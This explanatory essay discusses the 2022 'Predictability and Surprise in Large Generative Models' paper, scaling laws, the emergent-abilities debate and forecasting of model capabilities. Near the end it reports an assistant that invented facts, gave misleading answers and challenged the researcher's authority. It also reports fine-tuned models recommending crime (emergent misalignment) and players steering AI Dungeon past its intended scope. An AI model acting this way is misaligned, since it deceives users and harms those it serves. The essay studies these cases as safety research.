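# "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (Ganguli et al., 2022) and its implications for AI safety

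## The paper and its central claim

Thirty researchers at Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had founded the year before, posted *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* on 15 February 2022 and presented it that June at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They argued that developers can forecast how much large generative models (systems that produce text, images or code) will improve with size, but nobody can forecast which particular tasks a new model will manage, what people will ask of it, or what it will write in reply. In their view, the predictable improvement pushes companies to build and release such models, while the unpredictability makes the consequences hard to anticipate.

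Deep Ganguli and his co-authors had in mind GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, which DeepMind announced in late 2021 with 280 billion. Ganguli ran the experiments and wrote the text with Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Several co-authors, including Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had developed the forecasting method at OpenAI two years earlier and were now warning about its limits. The team offered the whole picture as their contribution, not the individual observations, most of which other researchers had already described. Their intended readers included policymakers.

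### Loss and the scaling laws

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, and a model's size usually means how many it has. In pretraining, developers run the model on a very large body of text and adjust the parameters in small steps to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well.

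Pretraining loss is the score for the exercise, taken on text the model did not train on. For a passage of T tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum; one to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L, and holds the same information in a form that is easier to picture: at a loss of 2.3 the perplexity is 10, and the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Neither number covers the later training, such as reinforcement learning, that turns a raw predictor into an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes that point while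 still calling loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

What made loss interesting was the regularity with which it falls. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, where neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed a power law:

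$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076, \quad N_c \approx 8.8\times 10^{13}.$$

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. For N = 1.5 billion, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. This 16% cut lowers the loss to 1.93 and the perplexity from 10 to just under 7. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by 16% again. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, and halving the loss would take a model about nine thousand times larger. Kaplan and his co-authors found similar laws for data and computing power. Ten times the computing power, split optimally between a bigger model and more training, cuts the loss by about 11%.

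The exponents are empirical fits, not derived from first principles, and the constant N_c has no deep meaning because it changes with how text is split into tokens. The law is useful to developers because they can train a few cheap models, fit a line to the results, and extrapolate to the loss of a model that would cost millions of dollars. The line must bend eventually, because the formula approaches zero loss and no model can predict human writing perfectly, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a bend in the range they tested. The law also doesn't predict how quickly loss will fall over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own test set has fallen about seven times faster per year since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

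Even this predictable part soon needed a correction, about how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more text. The 2020 advice was that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022, a month after the Anthropic paper appeared, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) concluded from more than 400 training runs at DeepMind that both should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each.

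Much of the disagreement came down to a technical setting. Developers shrink the size of the adjustments to a model's parameters over the course of a run, on a schedule that they fix beforehand. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for all its models. A loss read off partway through a long schedule is worse than the loss of a run that someone planned to end at that point, so training on smaller amounts of text looked less effective than it was, and this contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than data. Hoffmann's group matched the schedule to the length of each run. It also used larger models, most of them above 500 million parameters, where many of the earlier ones had fewer than 100 million. Its formula has a separate term for each limit on performance:

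$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text itself is partly unpredictable. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. Minimising the loss for a fixed number of operations C gives a best model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and a best amount of data proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). The two fitted exponents are close to each other, so both quantities grow roughly as the square root of the budget, and the best ratio between them hardly changes with scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) puts that ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter and Gopher on about one.

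Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their recipe on a new model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It used about the same computing power as Gopher and a quarter of the parameters, and outperformed it on a large range of tasks. Loss still fell smoothly with scale, but developers who had followed the earlier advice had trained worse models than they could have for the same money, and parameter count alone was a poor guide to how good a model is. In September 2022, Anthropic condensed *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* into a two-page policy memo with the same title, and wrote there that general performance improves predictably if developers scale up size, computing power and data "in the correct proportions".

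### Four features, and three things one might fail to predict

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" attributes four features to these models. The predictable one is smooth general capability scaling. Loss falls with scale according to a measured law, and average performance over many tasks tends to rise as loss falls. The second relationship is a looser correlation, but it is the one that matters to anyone who wants to use a model. The next feature, abrupt specific capability scaling, is a sudden rise in performance on one task as models grow. The paper's examples are addition, a broad knowledge test and programming. The last two features are open-ended inputs and outputs. A model accepts almost any text as input, so people can set it tasks that its developers never thought of, and it can produce almost any text as output, even when the input stays the same.

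The paper's conclusion combines the last three features into the single claim that a model's inputs, capabilities and outputs are hard to anticipate before training. It helps to consider these separately, because they are different kinds of ignorance and developers face them at different times.

- **Before training**, they do not know which tasks the finished model will be able to do. This is a failure of forecasting, and a better forecasting method would reduce it.
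- **After training**, the model's parameters no longer change, but nobody has tried more than a sliver of the possible inputs. Some abilities therefore go unnoticed until a user happens on them. A perfect scaling law for every known task would not help here, since the trouble is that no one has thought of the task. Developers have to search.
- **When a user types something in**, nobody knows exactly what will come back, in part because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A developer can run one prompt a thousand times and learn the spread of answers to it, and may still know little about the answers to a reworded version.

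Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. An ability may appear suddenly at a certain model size on a standard test that every developer runs on the first day. Forecasters would have failed to predict it, but it would not stay hidden in the finished model. An ability can also be surprising without appearing suddenly. In one of the paper's experiments, accuracy at predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend rose with model size without a sharp jump, and the surprise was that a general text predictor could do the task at all.

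### How a smooth average can hide sudden changes

The same models can improve both smoothly overall and abruptly on particular skills. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than the conditions on a given day. To take an invented example, suppose a model either has or lacks each of 1,000 skills, and the skills appear at different model sizes, spaced so that every tenfold increase in parameters adds 250 of them, so the total rises steadily even though each skill appears abruptly.

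| Parameters | Skills present | Average score | Score on one skill that appears at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 million | 250 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 500 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 billion | 750 | 75% | 100% |
| 100 billion | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The average rises steadily, including between the rows. For example, going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters adds about 75 skills, or 7.5 points. Someone who had tested only the three smallest models could extend the line to 10 billion parameters and correctly forecast 75%. But they could not tell from the averages which 250 of the 500 missing skills the larger model would gain, and every model they had tested scored zero on the skill in the last column.

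A jump in a skill can be even harder to see in the loss when the skill is rarely needed, because the loss weights each skill by how often ordinary text requires it. Suppose a certain kind of sum accounts for one token in a million, and learning to do it lowers the loss on those tokens from 7 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.000007, compared with 0.37 for the tenfold increase in size in the earlier example.

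Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory that yields a scaling law. They assume that a model learns discrete skills in order of usefulness, and that the k-th skill is relevant to a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1). After n skills, the loss that can still be removed is the sum of the shares of the unlearned skills, which shrinks as n^−α. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and loss falls as a power of size towards a floor. They then built a case where the assumptions hold. Small neural networks had to learn 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular digits of a 100-digit binary string contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly,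 around a particular size and roughly in order of frequency, while the mean loss across all subtasks followed a smooth power law.

The argument shows only that sudden jumps in individual skills are compatible with a smooth average. If all 1,000 skills in the table instead improved together, each scoring 25% at 100 million parameters, 50% at 1 billion and so on, the column of averages would be identical. A smooth average is therefore equally good evidence for a thousand sudden changes and for none, and we can tell which occurred only by looking at the individual skills.

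Michaud and colleagues got less tidy results in real language models than in their constructed case. They measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens across a family of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but more typically it improved at several. Their theory could explain this if most tokens draw on many skills at once, but they conceded that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also conceded that some of the sharp drops might be noise, since they had not trained several copies of each model to check. Later work gives the idea some support. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues split language-model loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had obscured. Neither result establishes how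 often an ability that people care about appears without warning.

Ganguli et al. concluded from the four features together that outside intervention could improve the odds of a good result. A developer can estimate what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be on average, which makes building one look like a sound investment, so they expected more and more organisations to do it. But nobody can list in advance what such a model will do, so those organisations would be releasing systems whose harms they could not fully foresee.

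## Evidence from scaling curves: sudden jumps and how they are measured

### Three published jumps

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" uses three curves from other groups' papers to support its claim that specific capabilities can improve abruptly as models get larger. Each curve shows the scores on one test for a family of models that differ mainly in size.

The curve with the largest jump shows GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition. Every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Gopher's curve shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, on which guessing earns 25%. The Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The third curve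 is for a family of Google models that write short programs. The share of their programs that solved the given problem rose very little as the models grew a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters, then rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion.

These numbers don't show clearly how abrupt the changes were, because so few model sizes lie near the jump. GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a factor of 13. Gopher has a wider gap, a factor of 40, between 7.1 and 280 billion. Gopher's two scores would fit a sudden jump at 100 billion parameters, but they would also fit a steady gain of about 19 points for every tenfold increase in size. The Google models include the closest pair of sizes, and the score rises only seven points between them.

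For forecasting, though, it matters less whether accuracy rose gradually or suddenly inside the gap. Either way, someone who had tested only the GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters, and found that they all failed at addition, had no obvious reason to expect 80% accuracy from the largest one.

Three hand-picked curves also can't show how common such jumps are. Ganguli and his co-authors gave only what they called an anecdotal estimate, based on their own experience, that jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. They asked for a systematic study of how often jumps happen, on what kinds of task, and whether anything gives advance warning.

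### Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

Later in 2022, Wei and colleagues called these jumps "emergent abilities", the term now in common use. They defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that therefore cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed that inference in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that the models had improved smoothly and that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

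Their argument starts from the power law for loss. Suppose that the loss on each token of a correct answer, ℓ, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The probability of getting one token right is then e^(−ℓ). If an answer has k tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy}(N) = \left(e^{-\ell(N)}\right)^{k} = e^{-k\,\ell(N)}, \qquad \ell(N) = \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a},$$

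where N₀ and a are positive constants. For a long answer, accuracy stays close to zero until each token is nearly certain, and then rises fast. A gentler rule, such as counting how many tokens are wrong, gives about k(1 − e^(−ℓ)), which declines gradually. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred sums, and so looks as if it can't add at all.

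Applied to the GPT-3 addition scores, with three digits to get right, the formula gives the following.

| Parameters | Whole sum right | Each digit right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Under 1% | Under 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The right-hand column rises less dramatically, but it still goes from 43% to 93%. Expressed as loss, that is a fall from 0.84 to 0.07 per digit, a factor of 11. For the same increase in size, the 2020 scaling law predicts that the average loss on ordinary text would fall by about 18%. So even after we allow for the scoring rule, addition improved far faster than text prediction in general.

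The calculation is rough because the sum of two three-digit numbers can have four digits, and one wrong carry can make several digits wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors in different digits are not independent, and claim only that the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested whether the scoring method produces the sudden jumps, using GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scoring reproduced the sudden rise on answers of four or five digits. The rise became smooth when the same outputs were scored by the number of edits needed to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. But only four GPT-3 models were publicly available at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.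 Neither curve therefore shows what happens between the two largest models, a 26-fold gap in size where the jump is supposed to occur.

For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues relied on published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that many researchers contributed. Signs of emergence appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules. More than 92% of the cases that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent by hand used either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the model puts the most probability on the right option and zero otherwise. The 92% figure is meaningful only if BIG-Bench uses those two rules for a much smaller share of its tasks overall. In a more direct test, they took tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump under the multiple-choice grade and rescored the models with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.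 For a two-option question, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right answer. If that probability moves from 49% to 51%, the multiple-choice grade jumps from 0 to 1, while the Brier score falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where as far as they knew nobody had reported any. One experiment used small networks that compress photographs and then reconstruct them. The average error falls gradually as the networks grow. But if a photograph counts as reconstructed only when its error is below a chosen cutoff, the networks seem to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule is enough to create the appearance of emergence. The experiment doesn't establish whether scoring rules fully explain emergence in language models.

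### What a smoother score leaves unexplained

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) accepts the mathematics but rejects the word "mirage". He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump improves steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% over a short period. Both measurements are correct, but the second matters more if the aim is to get over hurdles.

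Much of what people want from a model requires every step to be right. A 100-step chain of reasoning succeeds 0.6% of the time if the model gets 95% of steps right, 37% of the time at 99%, and 90% of the time at 99.9%. A user who needs a working program or a valid proof gets little from one that is 95% correct. This also matters for misuse, since an attack on a computer system that fails at one essential step usually fails altogether.

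Barak also argues that for many real tasks, nobody knows how to break the work into simpler parts and track progress on each, especially before any model has managed the task. A developer might therefore predict the next model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it would solve.

The smooth curves used to argue against emergence were all drawn after the large models' results were known. I think this is the most important gap in that argument, and it is easy to miss because the curves look so much like forecasts.

 

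A real forecast of GPT-3's addition score from smaller models would have been fragile. If someone had tested models of 6 and 13 billion parameters, found scores of 1% and 8%, converted both to a loss per digit, and extended the power law to 175 billion parameters, they would have predicted 72%, not far from the actual 80%. If the 1% had come from a model of 3 billion parameters instead, the same method would have predicted 42%. They would also have had to decide beforehand that loss per digit was the right measure to extend.

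It is not always obvious what to measure. Wei and colleagues plotted the log-probability that models gave to right and wrong multiple-choice answers, and found that both rose slowly together until training passed about 10²² operations, when they diverged. Before then, the curve for right answers showed steady progress even though the models were getting no better at choosing them. Addition at least has a correct string of digits to measure against, but nobody has an equivalent for a model's ability to hide what it can do, or to break into a computer by a method that no one has written down.

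Some jumps also appear in the loss itself, so the choice of scoring rule cannot be their cause. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. For each amount of computing power, they searched for the best model size and training settings and recorded the lowest loss. In six of the ten tasks, the loss improved slowly or barely at all over a wide range of computing power, then dropped fast.

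They then looked inside the models with linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a particular quantity from a model's internal activity. While the loss on addition was still flat, the models had already begun to compute the carries for the early digits. A model that could add 16-bit numbers relied on these carries, since erasing them raised its loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while a random erasure of the same kind had almost no effect. The models were therefore making gradual progress, but only researchers who already knew the algorithm and what to look for could have found it. Each model learned a single task, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same thing happens in a general model.

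Chance also affects the shape of scaling curves. Developers usually train one model at each size, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines the results of training many. The researchers trained small models on addition with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. They repeated the training hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with models that had mostly learned to handle longer sums in one and models that had not in the other. Depending on the seeds, the same set-up could produce a smooth curve or a sudden one. The share of models that succeeded rose mostly gradually with size, even where the most common score jumped. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure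 based on loss.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5, though they had to simulate fresh training runs by randomising its last attention layer and output layer and then training it further. They used 80 seeds and a training mix containing 10% MMLU questions. The version with 0.5 billion parameters scored either near 0% on the test or at least 25%, depending on the seed, while the version with 1.5 billion consistently scored around 25% or better. Random guessing scores 25%, so the split was largely between models that had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and models that had not.

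An individual model may really have an ability or lack it, whatever the scoring rule, but the size at which the ability appears may be partly chance, so these results don't fully support either side of the argument. We can't tell from the published curves for GPT-3 and Gopher how much of their jumps was due to chance, because repeating the largest runs dozens of times would cost too much. A sensible forecast for such a task would give the probability of success at each model size and the expected score if the model succeeds.

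### Forecasting test scores in advance

The most direct way to test whether specific abilities are predictable is to try to predict them. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described researchers as divided over how unpredictable capability jumps are, and unable to tell whether new methods would make them easier to forecast. In attempts so far, success has depended heavily on the task and on how far ahead researchers tried to predict.

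In 2023, OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to predict a large model's task performance from that of smaller ones. It fitted a power law to smaller models' results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and extrapolated across a thousandfold difference in computing power to GPT-4. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the overall trend was smooth, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

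One good forecast does not show that most tasks can be forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple function of pretraining loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28 (61%), performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. Sudden improvement was only one of these five patterns, so 61% is not the share of tasks with jumps. Some of the 28 could also follow a more complicated curve. Still, the link between pretraining loss and ability is weaker for single tasks than the averages suggest.

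Even on the same task, results could differ between laboratories. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Lourie and colleagues found that performance followed a clean trend in one group's models but rose and then fell in another's. The two groups had used some of the same training data but differed in details such as the number of answer options. Prompting also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance at adding large numbers jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. A forecast based on the old prompts would have missed that improvement, however well it fitted the data.

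Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got much better results under controlled conditions. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and for their main forecasts kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed at 20. Instead of predicting loss first and then converting it to a score, they predicted the score directly from computing power C:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

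where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. This has the same form as the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain jumps away, with computing power in place of model size. Krajewski's group fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much. Across twelve tests the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The table gives a selection.

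| Test | What it asks for | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 0.5 |
| LBPP | Programming problems | 1.5 |
| HumanEval | Programming problems | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | Factual answers, by exact match | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | Answers to school mathematics problems, by exact match | 5.6 |

These forecasts are useful, and they cover programming and exact-match tests of the kind that supposedly produce jumps. But Krajewski's group forecast across a short range, an increase in computing power about half as large as the 13-fold increase in parameters between GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model and its largest. More importantly, they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. For GPT-3's addition, that rule would have excluded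 every model below 6 billion parameters. Their method can forecast how fast an ability will grow once it has begun to show, but it is little help before then.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to get information from models that can't yet solve a problem. They give the model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, because it may still assign high probability to the crucial steps. They combine measures such as the model's uncertainty and how highly it ranked the expert's token, giving some tokens more weight than others. Using early training checkpoints, they forecast later accuracy across an 18-fold range of computing power with about half the error of existing methods.

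They also ranked 18 models on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming, checking each ranking on tests they had not used to choose the measures. The rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on general web text. This method is probably the most promising way to get earlier warnings, because it gives partial credit and people can decide beforehand how to give it. It requires a worked solution, so it can only cover tasks that somebody has already thought of and knows how to do.

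Even loss can be hard to predict from small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They could not find a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, and extrapolation magnified small errors in the fit. The researchers also note that better scoring rules reduce the irregularities on specific tasks without removing them.

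Reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, is harder to forecast than pretraining. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and tested how well language models and statistical methods could predict the rest of each run from its first 20%. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best forecaster scored 0.66 on the loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, but only 0.43 on the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning. None of the methods could reliably predict which runs would fail.

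## Evidence from experiments and use: what was found only after training

A scaling curve can show surprises only on tests that someone chose to run. Anthropic's researchers also wanted to show that large models have abilities nobody had thought to test, so in 2022 they tried their own language models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on two tasks that developers rarely gave to such models. In a third experiment, they measured how much rude or abusive text the models wrote.

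### Predicting who will reoffend

One experiment tested the models' predictions of whether criminal defendants would commit another crime. A commercial tool called COMPAS makes such predictions from 137 facts about a defendant. These do not include race, though some may correlate with it. The news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what later happened to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found the scores inaccurate and racially biased. Other researchers then gave short descriptions of defendants to people with little or no experience of criminal justice, and found their predictions similarly inaccurate and biased.

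Anthropic's team gave its models the same descriptions. Each listed the defendant's sex, age, current charge, earlier convictions and juvenile charges, then asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. The prompt began with 50 randomly chosen examples with answers, less than 1% of the data. The team compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, then repeated the test with the defendant's race added.

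Accuracy rose with model size, reaching 63% for the largest model against 66% for COMPAS. Adding race to the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy, but it raised the racial disparity in errors. To measure this disparity, the researchers looked at defendants who did not reoffend and divided the share of Black defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend by the same share for white defendants. A fair tool would score 1 on this measure. The ratio rose smoothly with model size from around 12 billion parameters. For the largest model it was 1.5 without race in the prompt and 2.21 with it, compared with 1.92 for COMPAS.

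A footnote in the paper gives the underlying rates, and for the language model they don't match the published ratio.

| | Wrongly flagged, Black defendants | Wrongly flagged, white defendants | Published ratio | Ratio implied by the rates | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 45% | 24% | 1.92 | 1.88 | 21 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race included | 30% | 12.6% | 2.21 | 2.38 | 17.4 |

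Rounding can explain the small difference for COMPAS but not the larger one for the model. The model is less fair than COMPAS by either ratio, so the mismatch doesn't overturn the finding. The choice of measure matters more, because the model wrongly flagged fewer people than COMPAS in both groups, and the gap between the groups was smaller in percentage points. Since the model's overall accuracy was slightly lower, it almost certainly missed more of the people who did reoffend. The team also compared accuracy for Black and white defendants and saw no clear trend with model size, though the largest models did slightly worse than COMPAS.

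The researchers warned that no algorithm can be fair on every measure at once, that datasets like this one contain errors and biases, and that outsiders can't compare a model precisely with a proprietary tool. They thought the bias probably came partly from the 50 examples and partly from the pretraining text, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. They also agreed with critics who say that nobody should use machine learning to predict reoffending, and said that language models should not do it. They chose the task because the harm was plain. Anyone with access to the model and 50 examples could have had a reoffending predictor, even though nobody had set out to build one.

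### Film ratings and toxic text

The second task, predicting people's film ratings, was less alarming. The data came from MovieLens, a collection of a million one-to-five-star ratings that about 6,000 people gave to about 4,000 films. Anthropic's team gave the model a person's age, gender and occupation, up to 500 films with that person's ratings, and the name of one more film. The model assigned a probability to each possible rating, and the team used the average rating, weighted by those probabilities, as its prediction. The team measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

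Random guessing gives an error of 1.91. The smallest model scored 1.06 and the largest 0.94, with a smooth decline between them. A simple baseline that predicts the average rating from the training data scored 0.98, and the best specialised system scored 0.82. The largest model had therefore learned something about individual taste, or at least about particular films, without being trained to recommend them. But its error was only 0.12 lower than the smallest model's, and still 0.12 higher than the best specialised system's.

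The researchers extended the trend and found that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best system, about 15,000 times as many as their largest model had. That implies error falls by only about 3% for each tenfold increase in size. They concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models as recommenders in this way for several years, so in this case the forecast was a reason not to spend the money. However, the extrapolation is very long, and the researchers noted that a better method could shift the curve.

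For the toxicity experiment, the team took 1,000 snippets of internet text, half of them toxic, and had each model write 25 continuations of every snippet. An automatic classifier scored each continuation between 0 and 1 for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. After adjusting for whether the snippet was toxic, the researchers found that toxicity rose smoothly and significantly with model size. DeepMind had seen a very similar trend in its own models.

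The result shows that a model can get better at predicting text while getting worse in a way that people care about. One plausible reason is that a better predictor is also better at continuing a toxic passage in the same tone. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't know how much difference a reader would notice, and classifiers of this kind can be biased against text by or about some minorities. Since half the snippets were toxic by design, the scores also don't measure how often the models would offend someone in ordinary use.

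### Surprises without jumps

None of the three experiments found a sudden jump like the one in GPT-3's addition scores. The paper nevertheless introduces the reoffending result as a case of "abrupt emergence", which its own smooth curves don't support. Most of the findings came as a surprise because nobody had looked for them earlier. Someone who had run the same tests on a series of smaller models could have extrapolated from the results and made a fair guess about the largest. The exception is the racial disparity, because there was little sign of it in models below about 12 billion parameters.

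*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a useful test for such cases, which is whether any available method could have anticipated the failure. Its example is a set of self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so their owners can avoid those conditions. Other systems fail in no pattern that anyone can find. By this test the COMPAS result was foreseeable, but only to someone who had thought to ask a text predictor about criminal defendants. The researchers picked the three tasks themselves, so the results can't show how many more such abilities a model has.

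One of the paper's two examples from use is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on a version of GPT-3 that its makers had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could steer the game to any topic, which gave them indirect access to GPT-3. The paper describes this as access to the model's full range of abilities, but it cites a 2020 Twitter post in which the game's creator, Nick Walton, called AI Dungeon a poor test of GPT-3 because the older GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any custom prompt. The episode is still good evidence that narrowing a model's apparent purpose does not limit what it can do.

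In the other illustration, a researcher asked an assistant built on the 52-billion-parameter model to say something offensive. It replied with a list of offences by other AI systems, some of them made up. It got both the year and the error wrong for IBM's Watson. For Microsoft's chatbot Tay, it gave the right year but the wrong error. When the researcher asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned the researcher's authority. This is a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often such replies happen.

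### Narrow training with broad effects

The abilities to predict reoffending and film ratings were unforeseen. Producing toxic text and inventing facts are better described as unforeseen behavior, because they concern what a model tends to do with abilities it already has. Later research has produced much stronger evidence about such behavior than the 2022 paper offered.

The best-known case came in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The training data were 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this broad side effect of narrow training emergent misalignment. Unlike an "emergent ability", it doesn't have to appear suddenly as models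 get larger.

Wang's group at OpenAI reproduced the effect and also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money fast. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of question had no such effect. The researchers traced much of the change to a pattern of internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour. This helps explain the result after the fact, but someone who thought of the training as "writing insecure code" would have had little reason to expect a model that recommends crime.

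How often it happens depends heavily on the questions asked. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rates as roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% comes from eight questions Betley's group selected because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the group had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

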